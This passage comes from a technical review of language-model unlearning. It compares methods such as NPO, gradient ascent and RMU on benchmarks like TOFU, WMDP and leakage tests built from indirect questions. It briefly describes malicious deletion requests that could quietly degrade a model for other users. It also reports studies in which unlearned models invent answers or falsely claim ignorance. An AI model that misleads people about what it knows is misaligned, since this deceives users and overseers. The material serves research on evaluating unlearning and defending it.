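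A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives better evidence that NPO tolerates a high learning rate. They trained a two-label classifier with 128 adjustable weights, so retraining it was easy. They then ran each method for 2,000 steps to unlearn 200 examples and keep 1,000, using a learning rate chosen for that method by search. When the forget and retain inputs came from separate clusters, the rate was 0.005 for NPO and 0.0005 for GA. Within 1,200 steps, both methods nearly matched the retrained model's predictions on the forget set. As training continued, GA drifted away from the retrained model on the retain set, with or without a retain loss, despite its lower learning rate. NPO with a retain loss drifted a little and then levelled off.

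### Finding the moment to stop

Zhang and colleagues found that the best time to stop GA varied from case to case without a recognisable pattern, so a developer can't assume that the six-step peak will hold for other runs. They could locate the peak only by measuring forget quality, which requires a retrained model. The forget loss can't be used instead, because gradient ascent keeps lowering it both before and after the peak.

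Because the learning rate declines over the planned length of the run, six steps of a 12-step run and six steps of a 60-step run produce different models. A stopping time found on one forget set therefore does not carry over to another, even if the model, loss and maximum learning rate are the same. The training-order experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that it would not carry over between facts learned at different stages either.

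How often the experimenter tests the model also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested it after every step on the 1 percent split, but only after every epoch (every 6 or 12 steps) on the larger splits. GA might have briefly passed the 0.05 threshold between two of those tests. The runs show that testing once per epoch would not have found a good stopping point on the larger splits. They don't rule out that one existed, though the difference may not matter to a developer.

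### The weight of the retain loss

Changing the loss weights also adjusts update strength. On the 10 percent split, Zhang and colleagues varied the retain loss weight from 0 to 5 and kept the NPO loss weight at 1. Utility rose throughout, as expected. Forget quality also rose as the weight went from 0 to 2, which surprised them, but fell between 2 and 5.

They conjecture that NPO removes specific facts while the retain loss preserves the form of an answer. A model retrained without Carmen Montenegro has learned this form from the other authors, so it would probably reply "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of" and then guess. NPO alone damages both the sentence and the fact. With a retain loss, the model keeps the sentence but fills in a wrong genre, which brings it closer to the retrained model and so raises forget quality.

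The decline at higher retain weights probably comes from the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has almost no effect. Raising the retain weight therefore changes the direction of a step more than its length. The NPO loss has one third of the total weight when the retain weight is 2 and one sixth when it is 5, so too little of each step goes into forgetting.

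A weight of 2 is not a general recommendation, because the best value depends on how much the model has to forget. With the standard weights, NPO with a retain loss still passed 0.05 when asked to forget 20 or 30 percent of the authors, but reached only about 0.001 at 50 percent. After Zhang and colleagues raised the retain weight to 5, it passed at 50 percent too, and with a weight of 12 it passed at 90 percent. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases. So a weight that was too high for forgetting 20 authors was suitable for forgetting 100. (The forget-quality scores for these large sets rest on the questions from the 10 percent split, since TOFU supplies paraphrased and wrong answers only for those.)

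Finding such a weight also required measuring forget quality, which involves comparison with a retrained model. The results therefore show that NPO has a good setting on TOFU across a wide range of forget-set sizes, but not that a developer could find it for knowledge learned in pretraining.

### The 2026 re-test on four model families

Prenkaj and colleagues repeated the TOFU comparison in September 2026 on DeepSeek 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion weights). They were testing a method that keeps the original weights frozen, and used GA, NPO and SimNPO as baselines.

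On the 10 percent split, all three baselines got high forgetting scores, but utility fell to between 0.00 and 0.21. NPO and SimNPO on Llama 3.1 scored 0.97 on forgetting, while utility dropped from 0.52 to zero. On the 1 percent split, NPO and SimNPO matched the new method on DeepSeek, and no other baseline equaled or beat it on forget quality. If both splits were trained for the same number of epochs, as in the 2024 runs, the larger split had ten times as many updates, which alone might explain much of the difference.

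NPO with a retain loss looked stable on the 10 percent split in 2024, but NPO looked broken on the same split in 2026. The utility metric cannot explain the broken models, because both teams used the same TOFU composite. The forgetting metric does affect how well a collapsed model scores. Prenkaj and colleagues plot one minus ROUGE-L, which ranks gibberish above a fluent answer that gives the wrong genre.

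A missing retain loss is a more likely cause. In the 2024 runs, plain NPO preserved far less utility on the 10 percent split than NPO with a retain loss, and Zhang and colleagues note that the retain loss mattered more as the forget set grew. Prenkaj and colleagues define NPO by its forget loss and do not report whether they added a retain loss. They list GA, NPO and SimNPO among the collapsed runs but not GradDiff, which includes a retain loss by definition. On Phi-3, GradDiff was also the only baseline to pass the forget-quality threshold on the 10 percent split. These results are consistent with their having run NPO without a retain loss. This explanation is less certain because their abstract claims that every baseline matched their method's forgetting only by losing utility.

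Default settings may also have contributed. Prenkaj and colleagues used the values recommended in the original TOFU paper for every baseline. That paper came out before NPO and SimNPO, so it has no recommended β or retain weight for either method. The learning rate is a less likely cause, at least for the Llama models, because Zhang and colleagues also took their learning rate from the TOFU paper.

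The models also differed. NPO had looked stable on Llama-2-7B, which was not one of the four models in the 2026 study. Huang and colleagues later saw almost no loss of utility on Llama-2-7B even under plain GA, so it may be harder to damage. But they also chose their own settings, which could also explain their result. Settling this would require running NPO with and without a retain loss on the same model, for the same number of steps, and reporting both scores after every epoch.

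Prenkaj and colleagues do report one piece of evidence that collapse is avoidable. On the RWKU benchmark, they trained Phi-3 to forget 20 real people, one at a time, using the best baseline settings from an earlier paper instead of TOFU's defaults. MMLU accuracy stayed within a point of the original 68.1 percent for every baseline. MMLU is a less sensitive measure than TOFU's utility score, and each run targeted only one person, but the model could still answer general questions after training with the same losses that wrecked models on TOFU.

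### Repeated deletion requests

A company that honours deletion requests will receive more than one, and each new update starts from a model that earlier updates have changed. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated this with out-of-copyright books in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and then unlearned them one by one, for one epoch each, starting with *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. They trained small added modules (LoRA) instead of the full weight matrices, so the updates were not strictly global, but the changes applied to every prompt.

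The tests of general ability were MMLU and MT-Bench, which grades a model's replies to open-ended questions on a ten-point scale. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.66 on MMLU and 8.18 on MT-Bench.

| Requests processed | GA: MMLU | GA: MT-Bench | GradDiff: MMLU | GradDiff: MT-Bench | NPO: MMLU | NPO: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 8.17 | 0.65 | 8.00 | 0.66 | 8.19 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 7.98 | 0.66 | 8.03 | 0.65 | 8.08 |
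| 5 | 0.31 | 7.57 | 0.64 | 4.94 | 0.62 | 8.03 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 7.43 | 0.61 | 4.48 | 0.55 | 8.00 |

GA lowered the MMLU score from the first request onwards, and the fifth request alone reduced it by another 18 points. GradDiff seemed safe for four requests, but the fifth reduced its MT-Bench score by more than a third. NPO declined slowly on MMLU and hardly at all on MT-Bench. A developer who had tested GradDiff on up to four requests would have had no reason to expect the drop at the fifth.

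Which model appears to have collapsed also depends on the benchmark. The GA model could still hold a conversation, but its MMLU accuracy fell to 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The GradDiff model did not fall below 25 percent on MMLU but could no longer hold a conversation. The GA model's score suggests that it had partly lost the ability to answer in multiple-choice format, or had begun to favour certain letters, so the drop overstates how much knowledge it lost.

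Results on a second model, Mistral-7B, show that MMLU accuracy can be a poor warning of collapse. After three requests under GA, it had dropped only from 0.607 to 0.605, but the MT-Bench score had fallen from 7.46 to 3.91. After the fourth request, every score was zero. After six requests under GradDiff, MMLU accuracy was the same as before unlearning, but the MT-Bench score was 2.68.

Dou and colleagues tried to limit the damage by cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. On Llama, they did this after the fifth request. GA had lost 35 MMLU points over the first five requests, and it lost another 11 over the next five. On Mistral, they made the cut after the third request, so the update that took GA's score to zero was the first one at the lower rate. A weaker update can thus make a model collapse if stronger updates have already brought it close, so the update strength a model can withstand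 depends on what earlier requests did to it.

The experiment is less informative about forgetting, because the Llama model had memorized little of the books verbatim. Dou and colleagues prompted it with 100 tokens from a book and compared its continuation with the next 100. Before unlearning, its ROUGE-L score was 0.153 on *Sherlock Holmes* and 0.138 on books outside the set of ten. GA lowered the *Sherlock Holmes* score to 0.143, but the model's MMLU score fell by eight points. NPO lowered the *Sherlock Holmes* score to 0.149, and some of its reductions were later lost. After the tenth request, the NPO model scored 0.150 on the nine books it had unlearned earlier, slightly above the original model's 0.147. These small differences could be sampling noise, but there is no sign that ten rounds of NPO had a lasting effect on the model's ability to continue those books.

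### Turning up one setting

Changing the number of steps, the size of the forget set or the number of requests alters several things at once. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) varies a single setting instead. Its method edits only three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along a small number of directions, so it is not global. It then repairs the side effects by training the model to match its original predictions on unrelated text. The sweep is still useful for seeing how the side effects of forgetting change with update strength.

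The method scores each target fact by how much likelier its answer is after a question that asks for the fact than after a matched question that does not. The score is a difference in average log-probability per token, and the edits must lower it by log 2, about 0.69, which halves the advantage. A setting called r_max caps the reduction required of each edit. With a cap of 0.05, reaching the target takes around 14 edits if each achieves exactly the required reduction, while any cap above 0.69 allows a single edit to do it. The total reduction required is the same for every cap, so the cap works much like a learning rate. Large values presumably cause damage because the method plans each edit with a linear approximation that holds only for small changes.

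The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP, averaged over its biology and cybersecurity questions, and on MMLU. The last column gives the MMLU points lost per WMDP point removed since the row above.

| Cap on each edit | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU points lost per WMDP point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 60.05 | 68.37 | – |
| 0.05 | 40.68 | 66.84 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 28.99 | 63.80 | 0.26 |
| 1.00 | 25.92 | 58.84 | 1.62 |

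As WMDP accuracy fell by the first 19 points, MMLU accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. Over the last 3 points, which brought the model's WMDP accuracy close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing, MMLU fell by almost 5. Each WMDP point removed near chance thus came with about twenty times as much MMLU loss as each point removed at the start. Chen and colleagues chose a cap of 0.25 for their main results, just before MMLU began to fall steeply. The curve for a global method could be steeper or gentler, and this experiment does not show which.

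### Comparing methods by a single point

Most papers report one result per method, at one strength. That settles a comparison only when one method both forgets more and preserves more than the other, which isn't the case for many of the comparisons people want to make. In the WMDP tests that Chen and colleagues ran on the same Llama model, NPO (with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions) lowered average WMDP accuracy to 36.9 percent and left MMLU at 58.4. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy to 32.6 percent and left MMLU at 53.4. RMU forgot more but also did more damage, so these results don't show which method is better at a given level of forgetting. Given how quickly the damage to general ability grew in the sweep, NPO's MMLU score might well have dropped below 53.4 if NPO had been run until it forgot as much as RMU.

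The choice of setting can also change how methods rank. At a cap of 0.25, the method proposed by Chen and colleagues had the highest MMLU score of all the unlearned models in that WMDP comparison. At a cap of 1.00, it scored 58.84, which would have put it behind two of the others. Researchers tend to tune their own method most carefully, while baselines often run on somebody else's defaults. Prenkaj and colleagues, for instance, studied several settings of their own method on TOFU but took the baselines' settings from the TOFU paper. Chen and colleagues also compared methods at matched levels of forgetting, which removes part of the problem, and their method still kept the most utility.

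The choice of when to measure a model can also change the result. Zhang and colleagues plotted forget quality against utility for each method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest. This favors GA, whose forget quality stays near its peak only briefly, because it assumes the developer knows exactly when to stop. A developer who trains for a fixed number of epochs would get a much worse GA model than the one in the plot.

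Combining forgetting and utility into one number makes matters worse. Prenkaj and colleagues also report a deviation score, taken from an earlier paper, which is the distance from a model that reproduces none of the forget set and all of the retain set. With f for the word overlap with the reference answers on the forget set and r for the overlap on the retain set, it equals

100 × √(f² + (1 − r)²)

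A model that has forgotten nothing (f = 1, r = 1) scores 100, as does one that produces only gibberish (f = 0, r = 0). When Qwen2.5 7B was trained to forget one TOFU author, most baselines scored between 50.4 and 92.9. A reader cannot tell from these scores whether the updates were too weak or too strong, and so cannot tell whether a different learning rate would have helped.

A curve over many strengths shows whether forgetting and collapse happen at clearly different strengths, and how wide the gap between them is. The two measures plotted limit what the curve can show. In the runs on Mistral, a curve of MMLU alone would have been flat until the model failed completely. A WMDP score near 25 percent covers only multiple-choice questions, and the hazardous facts may remain available in other forms.

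The damage to general ability can also vary at the same level of forgetting. When Chen and colleagues left out their repair stage, the model scored 29.2 percent on WMDP and 57.9 percent on MMLU. With the repair, WMDP accuracy was almost unchanged at 29.0 percent, while MMLU rose to 63.8 percent. The unrepaired model had therefore lost about six points of general ability without forgetting more. The repair worked only because it had to respect the forgetting requirement at every step. When they dropped that requirement, MMLU rose by just one more point, to 64.8 percent, and WMDP accuracy went back up to 44.6 percent.

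## Tests of collateral damage

An unlearned model can still write fluently and score nearly as well on a benchmark after losing most of what it knew about subjects close to the target. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the historical novelist Carmen Montenegro, then runs a 1,000-question benchmark that includes 20 questions about other historical novelists. The numbers in this table are invented.

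| Questions | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other historical novelists | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Everything else | 980 | 784 | 784 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80.0%) | 788 (78.8%) |

The model can no longer answer three quarters of the questions it used to get right about historical novelists, but its average benchmark score falls by only 1.2 points. Twelve new errors scattered across unrelated topics would produce the same drop. A longer benchmark with the same mix of questions would not help, because historical novelists would still make up 2 percent of it.

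Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. They sorted the knowledge the model should keep into 16 tiers by distance from the target. The closest tier covers facts about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. The table gives scores in percent.

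| Knowledge to keep | Original model | NPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 85.0 | 64.0 | 84.0 |
| Distant topics (tiers 6–15) | 47.6 | 38.0 | 18.8 | 44.8 |
| Nearby topics (tiers 1–5) | 36.0 | 20.8 | 13.6 | 37.6 |
| The shuttle itself (tier 0) | 44.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With NPO, the model lost one point on general knowledge and almost two thirds of its score on the shuttle. RMU left nearby topics intact but wiped out tier 0. The scores are consistent with 25 questions per tier. If so, NPO reduced the correct answers on the shuttle from 11 to 4, and the exact size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions.

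These models had trained on data from an older benchmark, whose retention test reuses the training questions. On that test, NPO's score for nearby topics rose from 27.7 to 76.5 percent, but on new questions about the same tiers it fell, as the table shows. The model had learned the answers to the retain questions without keeping the related knowledge.

Peleg and colleagues then wrote training data that separates target from non-target facts more finely. With this data, GradDiff's average over all the retention questions rose from 23.8 to 45.2 percent, compared with 51.1 for the original model. They conclude that every method except RMU gained substantially from the better data. That is true of forgetting, but on retention RMU gained three points and NPO lost one.

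*Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* reports that unlearning causes losses of harmless knowledge that standard benchmarks miss. These losses need not all be in topics closely related to the unlearned content, and the paper's test generator searches both those topics and broader areas.

### Why damage gathers near the forget set

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, explain the concentration with a least-squares model, which predicts a number from the dot product of an input vector and the weights. They assume that a true linear rule plus random noise of variance σ² generates the data, and that there are more examples than weights. The developer deletes one example with input x_f by running gradient ascent on its squared error. For a retained example with input x_q, the expected squared error then exceeds that of the retrained model by

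⟨x_q, x_f⟩² · c · σ²

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples n grows. The factor c depends on x_f, the step size and the number of steps, but not on x_q. Retained examples therefore differ only in their overlap with the deleted one. If all inputs have length 1, an example with an overlap of 0.8 suffers 64 times as much excess error as one with an overlap of 0.1.

In the proof, each step of size η multiplies the error on the deleted example by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖². It also shifts the error on x_q by 2η⟨x_q, x_f⟩ times the current error on the deleted example. With inputs of length 1 and η = 0.01, c is about 2.9 after 50 steps and 39 after 100, so doubling the number of steps makes the damage more than 13 times as large.

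Random labelling trains the model on the forget examples with their labels replaced by coin tosses. Dolgova and Stich analyse it in logistic regression with enough weights to fit all the data. Without weight decay (a pull of all weights towards zero), the score of a retained example changes by a weighted sum of the changes in the forget examples' scores. The coefficients in that sum come from projecting the retained input onto the space that the forget inputs span. With weight decay and unlimited training, the expected score of every retained example goes to zero, and a score of zero means even odds between the two labels.

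Further training on the whole retain set only partly repairs this. As weight decay becomes negligible, the model's outputs on the retained examples approach those of the retrained model, but its outputs on new inputs that overlap with the forget set can still be wrong. NPO's *Challenger* scores look similar, with high scores on the retain questions used in training and low scores on new ones.

Dolgova and Stich ran their main experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They deleted half of the couch photographs from an image classifier's training data and compared several unlearning methods with retraining, averaging over five runs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

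| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | New couches | Deleted couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 68.6 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 73.2 |
| SalUn | 94.3 | 81.2 | 43.0 | 67.2 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on all retained images and by 33.1 points on retained couches. The model then scored almost the same on the couches it was meant to forget and the ones it was meant to keep, so it had become worse at couches in general. But retained couches make up about 0.5 percent of the retained images and account for roughly an eighth of the lost accuracy, so most of the newly misclassified images belonged to other classes. Random labels did more damage overall but concentrated it less on couches, and did not reduce accuracy on new couches.

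Dolgova and Stich also sorted images of all classes by how closely their internal representations resembled those of the deleted couch images. The gap between the unlearned and retrained models was larger for the more similar images, in both the retained and the test data. They found the same pattern with other deleted classes and with a different type of network trained on photographs of house numbers.

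This evidence comes from image classifiers, and the proofs concern linear models. The *Challenger* scores suggest that damage concentrates in a similar way in a language model, although Peleg and colleagues measured distance by subject rather than by internal representation. Overlapping gradients are a likely cause in both cases.

Dolgova and Stich blame the targets that these methods impose. A retrained model still recognises 47.4 percent of the deleted couches because it has learned from the others, whereas training on random labels teaches a model to guess. They instead train a small network on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones and use its predictions as targets. This gave 97.4 percent accuracy on retained couches, but accuracy on new couches was no better than with SalUn. To find the vulnerable images without a retrained model, they take one gradient-ascent step on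 a copy of the original model and record the retained images on which its performance drops most. A developer could probably run the same check on a language model.

### When related knowledge should go too

Losing knowledge near the target is an error only if the model was supposed to keep that knowledge. For data removal, the standard for comparison is a model retrained without the deleted data. If half the couch examples are deleted, any accuracy the retrained model loses on new couches is due to the deletion itself. Only a loss beyond that counts against the unlearning method.

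Knowledge removal requires someone to decide which related facts the model should keep. A model that forgets the *Challenger* disaster should still know when the shuttle first flew, but not when it last flew, because that is the date of the disaster. Another topic in the tests by Peleg and colleagues is Steve Jobs's medical history, which a model should be able to forget without forgetting his career.

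A developer removing hazardous knowledge wants the model to forget the sample documents and other descriptions of the same procedure, but not ordinary biology. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) shows examples in which existing methods removed particular items in the unlearning data but left other knowledge within the intended scope. GradDiff also erased knowledge outside that scope.

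A falling score on related questions can mean success or failure, so a benchmark's designers need to decide before running the test which related facts a model should forget and which it should retain. Peleg and colleagues criticise a rival benchmark for basing this division on a model-built graph of facts, because target facts can end up among those to be retained. A model would then lose marks for correctly forgetting them.

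### Harmless words as triggers

Unlearning can also damage answers on unrelated subjects when the question contains words from the target topic. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L. After unlearning with the older training data, only the model trained with their own method still answered L. The NPO model answered C, and the RMU model repeated the word "Answer". On a whole set of such questions, NPO lowered the score from 70 to 58 percent and GradDiff lowered it to 42 percent.

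According to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), collateral damage can occur because a loss computed on a whole forget-set answer suppresses all its words, including the majority that carry no target information.

*Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect can reach people who never ask about the target. Unlearned models tend to treat words from the forget set as signals to invent an answer or feign ignorance. If common, harmless words appear often in that set, ordinary prompts containing them can trigger the same behaviour. A malicious deletion request could therefore degrade the model for everyone else without it being obvious. Companies that accept deletion requests should test the unlearned model on everyday prompts that share vocabulary with the request. Ren and colleagues add a term to the unlearning objective that confines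 forgetting to its intended scope, and report that it makes models significantly more robust to such requests.

### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

The format of a test can hide damage even when its subject matter does not. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3 8B Instruct. Five of them, including GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, push the model's predictions away from its original ones. Four, including RMU, disturb its internal activations, and three train it to refuse. The paper measures general ability with three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and two that require written output, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (following explicit instructions).

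They report that NPO did about as well as RMU on multiple choice but much worse on written output. The multiple-choice result can hold only for the average of the three tests, because they report MMLU scores of 46 percent after NPO and 60 percent after RMU. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer a refusal to the forget-set answer. Earlier papers had concluded that it offered no advantage in utility, and on MMLU it was not clearly better than the NPO family. But on the written tests it stayed close to the original model. TAR, a version of RMU hardened against later tampering, did much worse than RMU on written output.

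The two formats give different results because multiple-choice scoring compares only the model's scores for the letters A to D. On the biology questions, the model trained with NPO gave all four letters scores close to zero and gave meaningless tokens far higher scores. The test still records whichever letter scores slightly higher than the others. When asked about a risk of working with RNA viruses, the NPO and RMU models picked the same wrong letter. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate" and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

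*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger discrepancies in Zephyr-7B models that had unlearned the same kind of material. The middle column of the table shows how many open-ended questions about world knowledge were answered correctly.

| Method | MMLU (%) | World-knowledge answers correct | Instructions followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5 | 1,591 | 99.0 |
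| RMU | 57.5 | 1,597 | 98.4 |
| IDK+AP | 57.45 | 1,502 | 26.6 |
| SimNPO | 49.5 | 1,332 | 95.4 |
| NPO | 43.7 | 53 | 0.0 |

IDK+AP trains a model to say "I don't know" to forget-set questions and to answer others normally. It lowered the model's MMLU score by about one point and removed nearly three quarters of its ability to follow instructions. The NPO model had effectively collapsed, although its MMLU score was still well above chance. Three other models based on gradient ascent also scored exactly 53, so that is probably the score for a model that produces no real answers. Gu and colleagues downloaded several of these models ready-made, including the NPO one, and other settings might have done less harm.

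### False and unstable "I don't know"

Gu and colleagues also tested whether unlearned models are honest about what they have forgotten. They define an honest unlearned model as one that keeps its ability and honesty on retained knowledge. On forgotten material, it must really have forgotten, say that it does not know, and keep saying so when asked again. They count inventing a substitute for the missing fact as dishonest.

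This standard demands more than data removal does, because a model that guesses "romance" for Montenegro's genre may behave exactly like a retrained one and still fail. The original Zephyr model declined to answer only 1.85 percent of about 1,200 biology questions, so a low refusal rate after unlearning does not by itself show damage. But invented answers can be dangerous. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from the market because of severe cardiovascular risks, the RMU model made up a description.

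One test added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. To check whether models chose it for its meaning, Gu and colleagues replaced that text with "I like the weather in California". A model unlearned with NPO chose the fifth option 71.0 percent of the time with the first text and 71.1 percent with the second. (The paper calls this model Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another.) The original model's rate fell from 12.1 to 2.4 percent. In a test on Zephyr that shuffled the option's position, NPO's rates were 19.2 and 17.7 percent, close to the 20 percent expected by chance.

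A variant of NPO chose the fifth option, "I don't know", 57.14 percent of the time with either text, with a standard deviation of about 49.5 points across prompt formats. Those figures would be consistent with a model that always chose this option in four of the seven formats and never in the other three, which would mean its choice depended entirely on the prompt format.

When a model refused to answer an open question, Gu and colleagues asked it, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The table shows how many questions Zephyr refused at first and how many it still refused after the follow-up, both out of all the questions.

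| Method | Refused at first (%) | Still refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41 | 26.17 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 |

RMU's refusals were the least stable, but they covered only about 16 questions. After refusal training, the model gave up more than half of its refusals at the first follow-up. ReVa, proposed by Gu and colleagues, steers internal activations towards a state extracted from earlier refusals. Its refusals held up better, but in a longer test its refusal rate fell from 64 to 25 percent over five rounds. The second column is inexact because the model had to reply yes or no, and a bare "no" to that question is ambiguous.

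IDK+AP produced refusals without forgetting. The second model answered 70.7 percent of the hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly after unlearning, compared with 71.1 percent before. It refused 15.0 percent of the open questions at first, but only about 5.3 percent after the follow-up "are you really sure". The original model refused 5.6 percent after the same follow-up, so asking once more undid the training's effect on refusals.

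## Tests by indirect questions

An unlearned model may fail every question used in unlearning and still reveal the target knowledge when someone asks in a different way or many times. Both approaches leave the weights unchanged, so anyone with access to the model can try them.

Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. The model no longer names his country, but when a user asks on which continent he held citizenship, it answers "Europe". It may have used the fact it was supposed to have forgotten. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such questions and tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The facts came from Wikidata (through an older question set called MQuAKE) and from the Harry Potter novels.

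The benchmark's software pairs facts that share an item, such as France, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a question that depends on both facts without mentioning that item. Other question types combine facts differently. The examples below follow the benchmark's, except for the alias question, which is made up.

| Form | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Follow one fact to the next | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? |
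| Rule | Apply a general rule to one case | What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker? |
| Alias | Recognise another name for the same thing | Which school does the Boy Who Lived attend? |
| Shared property | Find what two things have in common | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? |
| Elimination | Rule out candidates until one remains | If the Minister is not Scrimgeour, who is it? |
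| Backward inference | Reason from a missing consequence to a false premise | If every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and Entity X does not, what follows? |

The benchmark's score is also called forget quality, but it has nothing to do with TOFU's p-value. It is

1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before unlearning)

and the results below give it in percent. A score of 100 means that the model no longer answers any of the questions correctly, and 0 means that its accuracy has not changed. Before unlearning, Llama answered 82.9 percent of the direct MQuAKE questions, so a score of 72 there would mean that its accuracy had fallen to about 23 percent.

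### Results by question form

The table shows forget quality on Llama-3.1-8B for four of the six methods. Attention shifting trains a model to pay less attention to the important words in the forget set.

| Question form | GA | NPO | RMU | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72.0 | 71.9 | 22.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain | 82.8 | 60.6 | 33.0 | −16.3 |
| Rule | 76.7 | 63.0 | 6.8 | −54.8 |
| Alias | 69.1 | 59.9 | 81.6 | 61.5 |
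| Shared property | 74.7 | 44.3 | 87.9 | 72.5 |
| Elimination | 33.3 | 31.4 | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| Backward inference | 88.6 | 26.8 | 10.6 | −43.9 |

GA and NPO look equally good on direct questions. On elimination questions, both scores drop to just over 30, and on backward inference, NPO drops to 26.8 while GA rises to 88.6. On all three models, each method's elimination score is its lowest or second-lowest among the indirect tests.

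RMU had the opposite pattern on Llama, scoring 22.0 on direct questions and 81.3 on elimination. A question that names several items from the forget set may disturb the model's activations more than a question that names one. On the two Qwen models, however, RMU scored lower on elimination than on direct questions.

Chained questions sometimes revealed less than direct ones. Forget quality was higher on chains in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and method. After GA, Llama kept 28.0 percent of its original accuracy on direct questions but 17.2 percent on chains. If a correct chain always needs the direct fact, then Llama failed about four in ten of the chains whose direct fact had survived. GA may have damaged the second fact (for example, that France is in Europe) or the model's ability to combine the two. The higher score on chains would then reflect collateral damage, although the benchmark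 counts it as better forgetting.

A negative score means the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning than before. With attention shifting, accuracy on rule questions rose to about one and a half times its original level. Unlearning probably didn't teach the model so many of the facts it was meant to remove, so something other than stored knowledge must be able to change these scores by 50 points or more.

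### Guessing, clues and weak reasoning

Information in the questions may influence the scores. Qian and colleagues build each elimination question from several candidate values of one relation. If the question lists them all and rules out all but one, a reader who knows nothing about the subject can pick the answer. The Dumbledore question needs no knowledge of the novels either, since its wording alone implies that Entity X is not his student. If many backward questions are like this, the scores of 26.8 for NPO and 88.6 for GA mostly show that the NPO model can still do simple logic and the GA model no longer can.

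Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some evaluations give the model substantial new information and so re-teach the knowledge they are supposed to test for. They recommend that tests add as little information as possible.

Lucky guesses can also make a model seem to remember. The right continent is easy to guess because there are few continents, and a name like Louis Joseph suggests Europe. Suppose a model knows the citizenship of 80 people out of 100 and guesses the right continent for half of the other 20, so it gets 90 chained questions right. After unlearning, it knows only 20 citizenships but still guesses the right continent for half of the other 80, so it gets 60 right. Forget quality is then 75 on direct questions and 33 on chained ones, even though every lost fact is gone. Guessing could therefore explain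 why NPO scored lower on chained questions than on direct ones, but it cannot explain why GA scored higher on chained questions.

Even when the model answers "Europe" because it retains a trace of the fact, the answer reveals less than the fact itself. The user learns something about Louis Joseph, but dozens of countries remain possible.

Poor reasoning has the opposite effect, because a model that can no longer combine two facts looks as if it has forgotten one of them. Qian and colleagues checked for this with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Llama kept 99.2 percent of its original score after RMU. It kept 49.9 percent after PALU, which flattens the model's predictions at the words that begin a sensitive answer, so PALU's failures on indirect questions are weak evidence of forgetting. BIG-Bench Hard tests general reasoning rather than each of the six kinds of indirect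 question. Asking the same kinds of question about facts the model was meant to keep would separate lost reasoning from lost knowledge more directly.

The benchmark also uses a second language model to split each question back into its component facts, and the pipeline discards questions that do not split correctly or that have more than one valid answer. Three graduates checked 50 questions of each form, and their quality ratings averaged above 98 out of 100. But they were asked whether each question contained the intended reasoning steps, and a question can contain those steps and still give away its answer. Experimenters could measure guessing by putting the same questions to a model that never learned the facts, or by swapping in invented names. The models presumably learned these facts in pretraining, so no model retrained without them is available for comparison.

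Qian and colleagues' published results for PALU on Llama are also inconsistent. They report a forget quality of 93.0 on MQuAKE, but their scores by question form range from −26.0 to 80.6, and no average of those could be 93.0. They do not name the dataset used for the breakdown, so it may be a different one.

### Repeated keywords and repeated sampling

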